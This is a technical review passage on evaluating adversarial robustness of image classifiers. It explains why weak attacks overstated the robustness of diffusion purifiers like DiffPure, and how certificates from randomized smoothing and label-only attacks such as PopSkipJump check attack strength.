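Lee and Kim attacked a shorter version of the purifier, which they call the surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so they replaced the defender's 100 reverse steps with 20 and backpropagated through those directly. The defender still used all 100 steps when classifying the attacked images.

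Combined with the original result, their measurements show what each change did on the smaller classifier.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Switching only from AutoAttack to PGD would have raised accuracy by 4 points, and an evaluator who saw that would have gone back to AutoAttack. Changing only the gradient would have lowered accuracy by 7 points, while changing both lowered it by 24. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because PGD took 200 steps and AutoAttack 100, but it shows that an evaluator who varies one setting at a time can miss most of a defence's weakness.

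The surrogate has to resemble the defence reasonably well. Accuracy was 46.84% with 20 reverse steps in the attacker's copy, 50.12% with 10, and 62.93% with 4. The reverse steps are those of the purifier's solver, and PGD's step length stayed at 0.007 throughout.

The better attack also reduced the apparent benefit of the reverse noise. Without that noise, DiffPure kept only 39.86% accuracy in tests by Nie and colleagues, 31 points less than the noisy version. They attributed the gap to the lack of randomness. When Lee and Kim used a full-gradient attack, the version without reverse noise kept 35.96%, only 11 points less than the noisy one. Most of the original gap had come from the first attack's failure against the noisy version.

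### Why AutoAttack did badly

AutoAttack's form of PGD shortens its steps when the loss has not risen often enough. Li and colleagues suggest that randomness interferes with this rule. A step that raises the average loss can appear not to under an unlucky set of draws, so the attack may shorten its steps too early. Their measurements with exact gradients confirm that AutoAttack is weaker than PGD on a version of DiffPure with five reverse steps, where accuracy was 62.70% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD.

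Sitawarin and colleagues, studying a different random defence, had offered another explanation, that AutoAttack accepts a point as soon as the classifier gets it wrong once. The 2026 results fit this explanation better. Du and colleagues ran AutoAttack's form of PGD with its usual step rule but kept the point with the highest loss. This left 42.75% accuracy, compared with 41.76% for ordinary PGD. If the step rule were the main problem, the gap should have been much larger. In the example they plotted, the loss at the first misclassified point was also well below the loss the attack reached later.

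### Exact gradients

Gradient checkpointing makes the exact gradient practical to compute. During the forward pass, the attacker saves only the image and the noise at each step and discards the network's internal values. During the backward pass, the attacker works backward one step at a time, recomputing each step from its saved image and multiplying the gradient by that step's derivative. The adjoint method has to reconstruct the path of images, whereas checkpointing uses the saved one. Du and colleagues found that these gradients matched those from ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

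Using checkpointing with 200 steps and 20 draws, Li and colleagues measured DiffPure's robustness at 45.83% on the larger classifier, 5.3 points lower than with the surrogate. Doubling the draws gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps instead gave 46.16%. Both changes are smaller than the variation between runs, about 1.3 points.

They also varied the optimiser, which the first evaluators had varied only within AutoAttack. With an ℓ2 budget of 1 and the five-step purifier, accuracy was 60.8% under PGD, 63.9% under AutoAttack, and 74.8% and 78.3% under two older optimisation-based attacks, even though the older attacks ran for 1,000 steps. Comparing optimisers gives better evidence of convergence than a sweep over draws, but they didn't double the steps and draws together.

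An attack that uses exact gradients can still be weak if it takes too few steps or draws. Chen and colleagues had already used checkpointing to attack DiffPure with exact gradients and measured robustness of 53.52%. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of that attack to too few steps or draws. Liu and colleagues' exact-gradient attack, with 20 steps and ten draws, gave a measured robustness of 55.96%. Both figures are higher than the 51.13% measured using the approximate surrogate gradient with 200 steps and 20 draws.

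The exact attack also let Li and colleagues test whether the long reverse process contributed to robustness. Using the DDIM sampler, which adds no noise during the reverse process, they cut the reverse steps from 100 to one. Accuracy under attack went from 41.21% to 41.41%, and accuracy on unattacked images fell from 93.50% to 91.80%. With this sampler, then, the longer chain did not measurably improve robustness. It did make the gradient computationally demanding, which had kept earlier attackers from computing it.

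### Scoring the attacked images again

Du and colleagues separated the attack from the evaluation. The attack saves one final image. A second program purifies that image as many times as the evaluator chooses, averages the classifier's scores and picks the class with the highest average.

| Budget | Attacked, 1 purification | Attacked, 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.53% | 41.76% |
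| ℓ2, 0.5 | 70.00% | 77.65% |

Averaging tends to produce the majority answer, much as voting does in a smoothed classifier. Under the ℓ∞ attack, most images were misclassified more often than not, so averaging lowered accuracy slightly. Under the weaker ℓ2 attack, it corrected many errors on images that were misclassified only occasionally. The two columns describe different defences, since DiffPure as first proposed purifies each image only once.

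DiffAttack, published in 2023, adds a loss on the intermediate images of the purification, and its paper reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure under this attack. Du and colleagues saved the attacked images from DiffAttack's code and used the same scoring program to purify each one afresh. Accuracy was then 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with 50. They attribute such gaps to counting successes during the attack, when a single failed purification is enough to count as a success.

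The close match between the published 46.88% and Lee and Kim's 46.84% was probably a coincidence, although it had looked like confirmation. The surrogate attack's result changed much less under the same rescoring, from 50.39% with one purification to 50.59% with 50. However, the classifier in that test was also less accurate on unattacked images, apparently because it used fewer reverse steps.

Rescoring reduced the adjoint attack's success the most. On a smaller sample, 91.67% of attacked images were still classified correctly with 50 purifications, compared with 93.33% of unattacked ones. Some of the attack's success in the 2022 test may therefore have come from purifications that failed by chance. If so, the original 71% somewhat understated accuracy under that attack, although it overstated the defense's robustness because the attack was weak.

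### Variation between runs

To measure the effect of randomness, Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times.

| Purifications per image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 54.44% | 5.36 points |
| 30 | 55.00% | 58.33% | 60.00% | 57.78% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 56.67% | 1.67 points |

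With one purification per image, two runs of the same attack differed by 10 points. Using fifty purifications reduced the spread to about a third of its original size, though this estimate is rough because it comes from three runs.

The choice of images again affected the result more than the noise did. The mean was 56.67% on these 60 images, about 15 points above the 41.76% on the full set of 510. The standard error for 60 images is about 6 points, so chance could explain much of the gap, though the gap is more than two standard errors.

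Measured robustness also fell on ImageNet, where the ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 and the samples were smaller. DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier had a robust accuracy of 40.93% in the original test and 38.71% when Lee and Kim attacked it with only 20 steps. It classified 22 of 100 images correctly under the exact-gradient attack, which used 50 steps.

### Why the identity gradient fails

Before 2023, most evaluators of purifiers used BPDA, which approximates the purifier's derivative as the identity. BPDA hardly works against DiffPure. In the test by Du and colleagues, BPDA with 20 draws reduced accuracy with 50 purifications from 93.72% to 86.08%. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accordingly list BPDA as ineffective for diffusion purifiers but accept it for other purifiers that have no usable derivative.

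The Gaussian example from the DiffPure paper helps explain the failure. Suppose natural images vary along some direction with variance s². Multiplying the derivatives of the noising and denoising stages shows that the purifier passes on a fraction

k = α s² / (1 − α + α s²)

of any small change in that direction. At α = 0.90, k is 0.90 for a direction with variance 1 and 0.009 for one with variance 0.001. The purifier keeps changes of a kind that natural images commonly show and removes nearly all of the rest.

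An attacker using the identity gradient assumes that k is 1 in both directions. If the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the second direction as to the first, the identity gradient points almost entirely along the second, where the purifier erases 99% of the change. Following it raises the loss by about 0.18 per unit of perturbation length. The exact gradient points mostly along the first direction, and following it raises the loss by 0.90, five times as much.

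More draws can't repair this, because every draw contains the same error. Averaging 20 of them gives a precise estimate of the wrong direction.

### An exact gradient that carries no information

Du and colleagues also attacked the energy-based purifier from *Stochastic Security*. The purifier changes the image over 1,500 steps, each moving down the gradient of a learned energy function and adding noise. When the energy network used smooth activation functions, accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under an attack using the exact gradient.

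However, the original purifier used a piecewise-linear activation function, and for that network they measured 53.5%. Each purification step contains a gradient of the energy, so differentiating the step requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for a piecewise-linear network. The derivative of each step is therefore exactly the identity, which makes BPDA and the exact attack identical, and both are weak.

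The 6.08% was measured on a retrained variant of the published defence. It makes the original's 53.5% hard to believe but doesn't prove that the original is equally fragile. Testing the original on adversarial images made to fool the smooth version would help settle that, because the attack would no longer depend on the original's uninformative gradient.

### Design choices made on the strength of weak attacks

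A poor attack can also mislead defenders about which design is better. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, guides each reverse step to keep the purified image close to the input. Lee and Kim compared two ways of measuring closeness.

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

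The purifier guided by structural similarity is nearly useless against the stronger attack. This makes sense because the input that guides the purifier contains the perturbation, so staying close to that input keeps more of the perturbation. A defender who tested only with BPDA would still choose this version, because guidance barely reduces robustness to BPDA and improves ordinary accuracy by up to 6 points.

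Nie and colleagues also advised placing DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network, which they found made it more robust. Lee and Kim tested this with their own attack and found that one such network's robust accuracy fell from 69.03% by itself to 58.24% behind a purifier, and to 52.97% with twice as many noising steps. Nie and colleagues' test had also put DiffPure about 5 points ahead of the best adversarially trained networks of its size that used no extra data, but by 2023 it was well behind them at this budget.

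### The defenders' replies

Lee and Kim also proposed a stronger purifier. It purifies the image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and averages ten such runs. Its robust accuracy on the smaller classifier was 55.82%, 9 points higher than DiffPure's.

That lead is uncertain because the attacks on the two purifiers were not equally good. The most successful surrogate for the new purifier used seven steps to approximate the 470 reverse steps in each run, while the one for DiffPure used 20 to approximate 100. An overly coarse surrogate had raised DiffPure's measured accuracy by up to 16 points, so the coarser approximation could account for the new purifier's entire 9-point lead. An exact-gradient attack on both purifiers would show how much of the lead is real.

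There is stronger evidence for ADBM, the purifier that Li and colleagues propose. They fine-tuned the diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images back into clean ones, whereas the usual training starts only from clean images. When ADBM and DiffPure each used five reverse steps and faced the same exact-gradient attack, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy and DiffPure 42.2%, each with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

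The ADBM paper also argues that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks alone is too narrow a test. The best adversarially trained network in its comparison kept 70.72% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack it was trained to resist, but 8.48% under an ℓ1 attack and 28.98% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1. ADBM kept 49.6% and 63.3% under the same ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. These results are a reason to prefer ADBM when the attacker's norm is unpredictable, but not when ℓ∞ attacks are expected.

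Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, give up the fixed reverse process and optimise the image directly. At each iteration their method denoises the current image at two or three noise levels. The high-noise result, u_c, keeps the broad structure, and the low-noise result, u_f, keeps detail. With two levels, the image then moves towards the target

u = u_c + γ (u_f − u_c),

where a larger γ restores more detail. They tested the method with PGD, BPDA and AutoAttack, all with averaging, and with an attack called DiffBreak. They report better ℓ∞ robustness than earlier diffusion purifiers without any training on adversarial examples.

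Their defence contains a trap for evaluators, which they point out themselves. During its own update, the purifier treats the target u as a constant to save computation. With plain gradient descent and step length η, the update is

x_next = (1 − 2η) x + 2η u(x).

An attacker who copies the code and treats the target u as constant when differentiating gets a derivative of (1 − 2η) times the identity, so the diffusion model no longer affects the gradient. Because PGD ignores the gradient's length, this attack is unintentionally equivalent to BPDA. Wesego and Rooshenas say that attacks on such purifiers must account for the target's dependence on the image, and that evaluations that don't can badly overstate robustness.

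### DiffBreak and its different budget

DiffBreak, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, attacks purifiers with perturbations that change slowly across the image. According to Wesego and Rooshenas, it can make standard diffusion purification collapse. The formula for k suggests that a purifier should let such slow changes through and remove fine-grained ones, because natural images vary far more at low spatial frequencies than at high ones.

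DiffBreak's results don't extend the sequence from 71% to 42% because, as Wang and colleagues note in their comparison of attacks, it limits LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features, and not the ℓ∞ change. Smoothly brightening part of an image by 20 levels out of 255 may give a small LPIPS distance, but it far exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Fine noise of 8 levels is within that budget and may give a larger LPIPS distance. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so accuracy under one limit doesn't bound accuracy under the other.

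Low accuracy under DiffBreak therefore shows that a purifier fails against changes a viewer might overlook. To compare DiffBreak with PGD, an evaluator would have to project DiffBreak's images into the ℓ∞ ball or apply the LPIPS limit to PGD. Wang and colleagues report that DiffBreak was less effective than their own attack when both had the same LPIPS bound.

### The cost of a strong attack

Li and colleagues point out that an attack with 200 steps, 20 draws per step and 100 reverse steps per draw calls the diffusion network 400,000 times for one image. The strongest settings in Salman and colleagues' sweep on smoothed classifiers needed 2,560 passes through a much smaller pipeline.

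Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 reverse steps into 40 gigabytes of graphics memory with ordinary backpropagation. An experiment with 30 network calls per purification took almost ten days on one A100 GPU. Checkpointing removes the memory limit but roughly doubles the computing time, because every step runs twice.

Du and colleagues timed three gradient methods on the same hardware:

| Gradient | Minutes per image |
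|---|---|
| Surrogate | 4 |
| Exact, with checkpointing | 18 |
| Adjoint | 23 |

The adjoint method was the slowest and the weakest. The surrogate is still useful for trying out settings before a final run with exact gradients. At 18 minutes per image, running all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about four months, so all these teams used only about 500.

The computing time is mainly a problem for evaluators, who must test many images. Someone who wants a single photograph mislabelled can wait 18 minutes, and may not even need the target's own purifier. Wang and colleagues made adversarial images on a short DDIM purifier and sent them unchanged to eight other purifiers, some based on diffusion and others on filtering or compression. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Every test used the same classifier behind the purifier, and the attacker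 had access to it, so an attacker without that access may do worse.

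## Checking an attack against certificates and gradient-free attacks

A smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified and empirical accuracy, so apart from sampling error, neither figure can differ from it by more than the gap between them. The DiffPure defence had no certificate, so when it kept 71% accuracy in its first test, nobody could tell how far that was above its true robust accuracy.

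The CIFAR-10 classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 42% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. If an attack limited to that radius reduced its accuracy to 45%, the true robust accuracy would be between 42% and 45%, so a better attack or certificate could change either figure by at most 3 points. If the attack reduced accuracy only to 65%, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 42% to 65%.

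### What makes the gap wide

A wide gap can come from a weak attack, a loose certificate or too few noisy copies during certification. The number of copies is the easiest to check. Even if all n copies get the same label, CERTIFY can't return a radius above σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the limits are as follows:

| Copies used to certify | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
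|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible radius | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* used only 200 copies, because each one requires a run of a large language model. On one of its datasets, the median certified radius was 0.456 for both models, which is the limit for 200 copies. For at least half of the certified inputs, all 200 copies must therefore have agreed, and the true radii for those inputs could be much larger. When many inputs are at the limit, certifying with more copies should narrow the gap at larger radii.

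The worst-case assumption behind the theorem can also make a certificate loose. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst base classifier is a linear one whose decision boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. If f labels a share p_A of noisy copies correctly, a perturbation of length d can lower that share at most to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ ).

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the real drop is often smaller. If f is linear with two classes, the smoothed classifier is identical to f and the certificate is exact. Replacing the network with such a classifier therefore gives a quick test of the attack code. The attack should succeed on every image when the budget is slightly larger than the image's distance to the boundary, and on none when it is slightly smaller.

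Salman and colleagues prove a related result that helps measure an attack's progress even when it fails. Let q(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that f labels correctly. However good the attack, the ratio

σ · [ Φ⁻¹(q(x)) − Φ⁻¹(q(x′)) ] / ‖x′ − x‖

can't exceed 1. Suppose σ = 0.25 and a perturbation of length 0.25 lowers the share from 90% to 70%. The ratio is 0.76, and no perturbation of that length could have lowered the share below 61%. A ratio near 1 shows that the attack is close to the theoretical limit. A low ratio could still come from either a weak attack or a classifier less fragile than the theorem's worst case, but if a second attack gets a higher ratio on the same image at the same distance, the first attack was weak.

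### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues tested how loose their certificate was by attacking an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They took images that the classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius R, then searched for adversarial examples within 1.5R and 2R. The attack succeeded on 17% of images at 1.5R and 53% at 2R.

Each successful attack limits how loose the certificate can be on that image. For at least 53% of the images, the true robust radius is less than twice the certified one. For the other 47%, the certificate may be looser, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

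A weak attack is a plausible explanation, because it maximised the average of the losses. The step length may also have been a problem, since every run took 20 steps of length 0.1, for a total path of 2.0. The largest possible certified radius R is about 0.98 at this test's failure rate (α = 0.01), assuming the usual 100,000 copies. For an image with that radius, the attack could reach distance 2R only by moving in an almost straight line. For an image with R = 0.1, a single step would cover two thirds of the distance to the edge of the 1.5R ball, which is too coarse. The 17% and 53% are therefore minimum success rates, and repeating the test using the loss of the averaged probability and steps scaled to R would probably raise them.

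### How a better attack narrowed the gap

In Salman and colleagues' sweep on CIFAR-10, which used the loss of the averaged probability, accuracy under attack moved closer to certified accuracy as the number of draws rose to 128. The classifiers and certificates stayed the same, so the gap narrowed only because the attack overestimated robustness less. The gap that remained at 128 draws could be due to the attack still overestimating robustness or the certificates underestimating it.

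However, each of their curves takes the best result across four noise levels. At radius 0.5, the best certified accuracy is 43%, from the classifier with σ = 0.5, and a different classifier may have the best accuracy under attack. The two curves still bound the highest true robust accuracy among the four classifiers, but the distance between them may not equal the gap for any single classifier.

Certificates can also be used to compare defences without depending on the strength of the attack. Salman and colleagues trained new classifiers on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, which raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%. The new classifiers' certified accuracy was higher than the old ones' accuracy under attack. A stronger attack could only lower the old classifiers' accuracy, so the improvement is real. If both groups had only been attacked, the new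 classifiers might have scored higher because PGD was less effective at finding their adversarial examples, not because they had fewer.

### An apparent success inside the certified radius

Sometimes an evaluation program reports a successful attack at a distance smaller than R. If the certificate is valid, g classifies the attacked point correctly, so the reported success must come from an error in the scoring or the code.

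Suppose σ = 0.25 and f labels 90% of noisy copies of the original image correctly, which gives R = 0.32. At distance 0.30, the share of correct copies could be as low as 53%. At 53%, a majority vote over 50 copies would be wrong about 27% of the time if ties count as correct. PREDICT with 1,000 copies would abstain about 90% of the time, and the program would report a successful attack if it counts abstentions as errors. With 10,000 copies, PREDICT would return the right label more than 99% of the time.

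Cohen and colleagues suggest a stricter certificate for defenders who worry about forced abstentions, one that guarantees the correct class a clear lead rather than a bare majority. In this example, the defender could guarantee a 60% share up to a radius of 0.26, and at that share 1,000 copies are nearly always enough to avoid abstaining.

Mismatched units can also make an attack seem to break a certificate. Cohen and colleagues add noise to the pixel values and then standardise the colour channels, which for CIFAR-10 means dividing by about 0.2. If an evaluator adds the noise after standardising, the radii are in standardised units, and a radius of 0.5 covers pixel changes of length only up to about 0.1. The evaluator might then wrongly count a pixel attack of length 0.3 as inside the certified radius.

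The certificate can also be wrong. At α = 0.001, the expected number of invalid radii among 10,000 images is at most ten. Attacks should succeed inside R even less often, because an attack can succeed within an invalid radius only if the network is close to the theorem's worst case and the attack finds the right perturbation.

An evaluator can separate these causes in three steps:

1. Recompute the distance between the saved attacked image and the original, in the units of the certificate.
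2. Classify the attacked image again with 100,000 fresh noisy copies. If the correct class wins, the success came from vote noise or abstention.
3. If the image is still misclassified, certify the original again with fresh noise. If the new radius still includes the attacked image, look for a bug.

### Matching the noise level

The attack and the certificate have to use the same noise level σ, because changing σ changes the classifier. Moon and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.1 but certified one with σ = 0.25. On the images before robustification, they report 55.58% certified accuracy and 53.01% accuracy under PGD with ten restarts. If both figures described the same classifier, the lower bound on its robust accuracy (55.58%) would be above the upper bound (53.01%).

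The difference in noise levels alone can explain this reversal, though vote noise in the worst-of-ten scoring may also have contributed. ImageNet shows the same reversal, with 12.68% certified accuracy and 8.61% accuracy under attack, and the certified classifier again used more noise.

Certificates may need more noise to reach the attack's budget. At σ = 0.1, the certified radius is only 0.38 even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, so no image could be certified at the attack's budget of 0.5. At the ImageNet budget of 3.0, σ would have to be at least 0.79, while the attacked classifier used 0.25. An evaluator could also attack the noisier classifier, which would give the attack's bound and the certificate's bound on the same classifier.

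### Matching the norm and the set of inputs

An ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 radius of the same size describe very different sets of images. If each of d pixel values changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is √3072, or about 55.4, so the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. Conversely, an ℓ2 certificate with radius 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255.

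Salman and colleagues used this conversion to report a certified accuracy of 68.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. The certificate also covers a change of 111 brightness levels in a single pixel value, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Even a perfect ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 might therefore leave accuracy well above 68.2%. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.435 is a better check because it searches the same ball the certificate covers.

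On one dataset in the intrusion-detection study, accuracy is 91.4% under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.05, and certified accuracy is 67.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05. The attacker controls 14 features, so the attack can reach an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187. The matching certified accuracy is the one at that radius, which the study reports as 55.0%.

The 91.4% also needs correcting because it covers only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The smoothed classifier labelled about 79% of all inputs correctly, so its accuracy under attack over all inputs is roughly 72%. The two corrections partly offset each other and shrink the gap from 24 points to about 17. The attack was also weak because the perturbations were made for a separate decision-tree model and then transferred. A direct attack might narrow the gap further.

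For the study's larger ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, the matching radius is 0.56. With σ = 0.25 and 200 copies, no certificate can exceed 0.46, so certified accuracy at 0.56 is zero for any classifier. A useful comparison would need more copies or more noise.

### Attacks that use only labels

You can't tell from a certificate why the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is wide, and many randomized defences have no certificate. Attacks that use only the returned labels provide another check, because misleading gradients can't affect them. If such an attack succeeds within the budget on images where randomized PGD failed, the PGD result overstated robustness.

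HopSkipJump, a label-only attack from 2019, starts from a misclassified image and repeats three operations:

1. It searches along the line to the original image for the decision boundary, halving the interval after each query.
2. It queries many random points around the boundary and uses their labels to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class.
3. It moves in that direction and returns to the first operation.

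Random answers can make the boundary search fail, because one wrong label sends it into the wrong half of the interval. If 5% of answers are wrong, a ten-query search gets at least one wrong answer 40% of the time.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, adapted the attack to random answers. Their version assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line. After each answer it updates its estimates of the curve's centre, steepness and noise, then queries the point expected to be most informative. It uses those estimates to decide how many labels it needs for the next direction. The expected alignment with the true direction is about

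1 / √( 1 + (d − 1)/(n a²) ),

where n is the number of labels and a measures how strongly the answers depend on the side of the boundary. This has the same form as the alignment formula for randomized PGD. With noise-free answers and a starting point exactly on the boundary, a² is 2/π, so an alignment of 0.71 takes about 4,800 labels on CIFAR-10. If 5% of answers are flipped, the attack needs about 23% more.

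On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues changed a fixed share of the labels at random and measured the median distance to the decision boundary along the direction each attack found. They divided all distances by √d.

| Wrong answers | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
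| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

An evaluator using HopSkipJump would conclude that giving random answers to 5% of queries made the classifier almost four times as robust. PopSkipJump showed no such gain and used only about 35% more queries than HopSkipJump at that noise level.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested dropout, random cropping and Gaussian noise added to the input. These defences added almost no robustness compared with the same network without randomness. In a separate test with labels drawn at random from the network's probabilities, PopSkipJump did about as well as PGD and another white-box attack, although those attacks used exact gradients and ran without noise.

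The Gaussian-noise defence returned the label of a single noisy copy instead of a vote over many. The distances still apply to smoothing because they are measured to the point where the correct and wrong labels are equally likely, which is the decision boundary of the smoothed classifier g. An evaluator can compare these distances directly with the certified radius R.

### Label-only attacks on smoothing

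In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested majority votes with HopSkipJump and two other label-only attacks, SurFree and RayS. They attacked 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries each. Smoothing lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 3 points at σ = 0.05 and by 12 points at σ = 0.15. They also tested a network trained on noisy images, with σ = 0.25.

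The attacks' perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. The attacks also needed larger perturbations when the defender used fewer votes. Maho and colleagues conclude that a little noise and a few votes are enough for a practical defence, although a large certificate requires more of both.

That conclusion holds for these attacks under this query limit, but it is weak evidence about the robustness of g. The decision boundary of g doesn't depend on the number of votes, so if an attack needs larger perturbations when there are fewer votes, it's probably because the attack works poorly with random answers. Maho and colleagues trace the effect to the boundary search, which repeatedly queries points where the vote is nearly tied. RayS depends less on that search, and the change in vote count affected it less. They didn't test PopSkipJump, which was designed for this problem.

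The factor of 30 also suggests that the upper bound is loose because the label-only attacks were far from finding the closest adversarial examples. Cohen and colleagues' attack succeeded within 2R on more than half of the images despite its poor objective, although the classifiers and samples were different.

Because the certificate covers g and not the finite vote, Maho and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that the vote misclassifies with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The vote misclassifies a point on the boundary of g only about half the time, so an attacker who wants a higher success rate has to move the input slightly past the boundary.

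If a label-only attack succeeds on an image where PGD failed, that is strong evidence that PGD missed an adversarial example. An unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of robustness, partly because label-only attacks need so much computation. With 10,000 votes per answer, 2,000 queries take 20 million forward passes per image. PopSkipJump needs less computation because it queries single noisy copies, but it can still take a million queries at high noise levels. Randomized PGD needs far less computation than either, so it makes sense to reserve label-only attacks for a small sample of images on which PGD failed.

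### A wrong label with a large certificate

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within a certified radius of the input, but that label can be wrong. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostCert, an attack that creates misclassified ImageNet pictures with large certified radii. GhostCert runs PGD over many noisy copies of a picture and changes only the parts that most influence the classifier.

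In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. A perturbation of ℓ2 norm 4 made the classifier give a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. An earlier attack on the same image needed a perturbation of norm 13.28 and reached a certified radius of 1.14.

GhostCert maximises the average loss over the noisy copies. This is a poor objective for flipping the majority vote, but it suits an attacker who wants nearly every copy to be misclassified, because increasing the loss still helps after the majority has changed.

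Both certificates in the example are valid, as Vo and colleagues stress. Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so the pictures had to be at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 apart, and they were 4 apart. Certified accuracy is unaffected, because evaluators compute it on the original test images and count only correct labels. But a system that treated a large radius as a sign that a picture was genuine would accept the altered picture more readily than the original.
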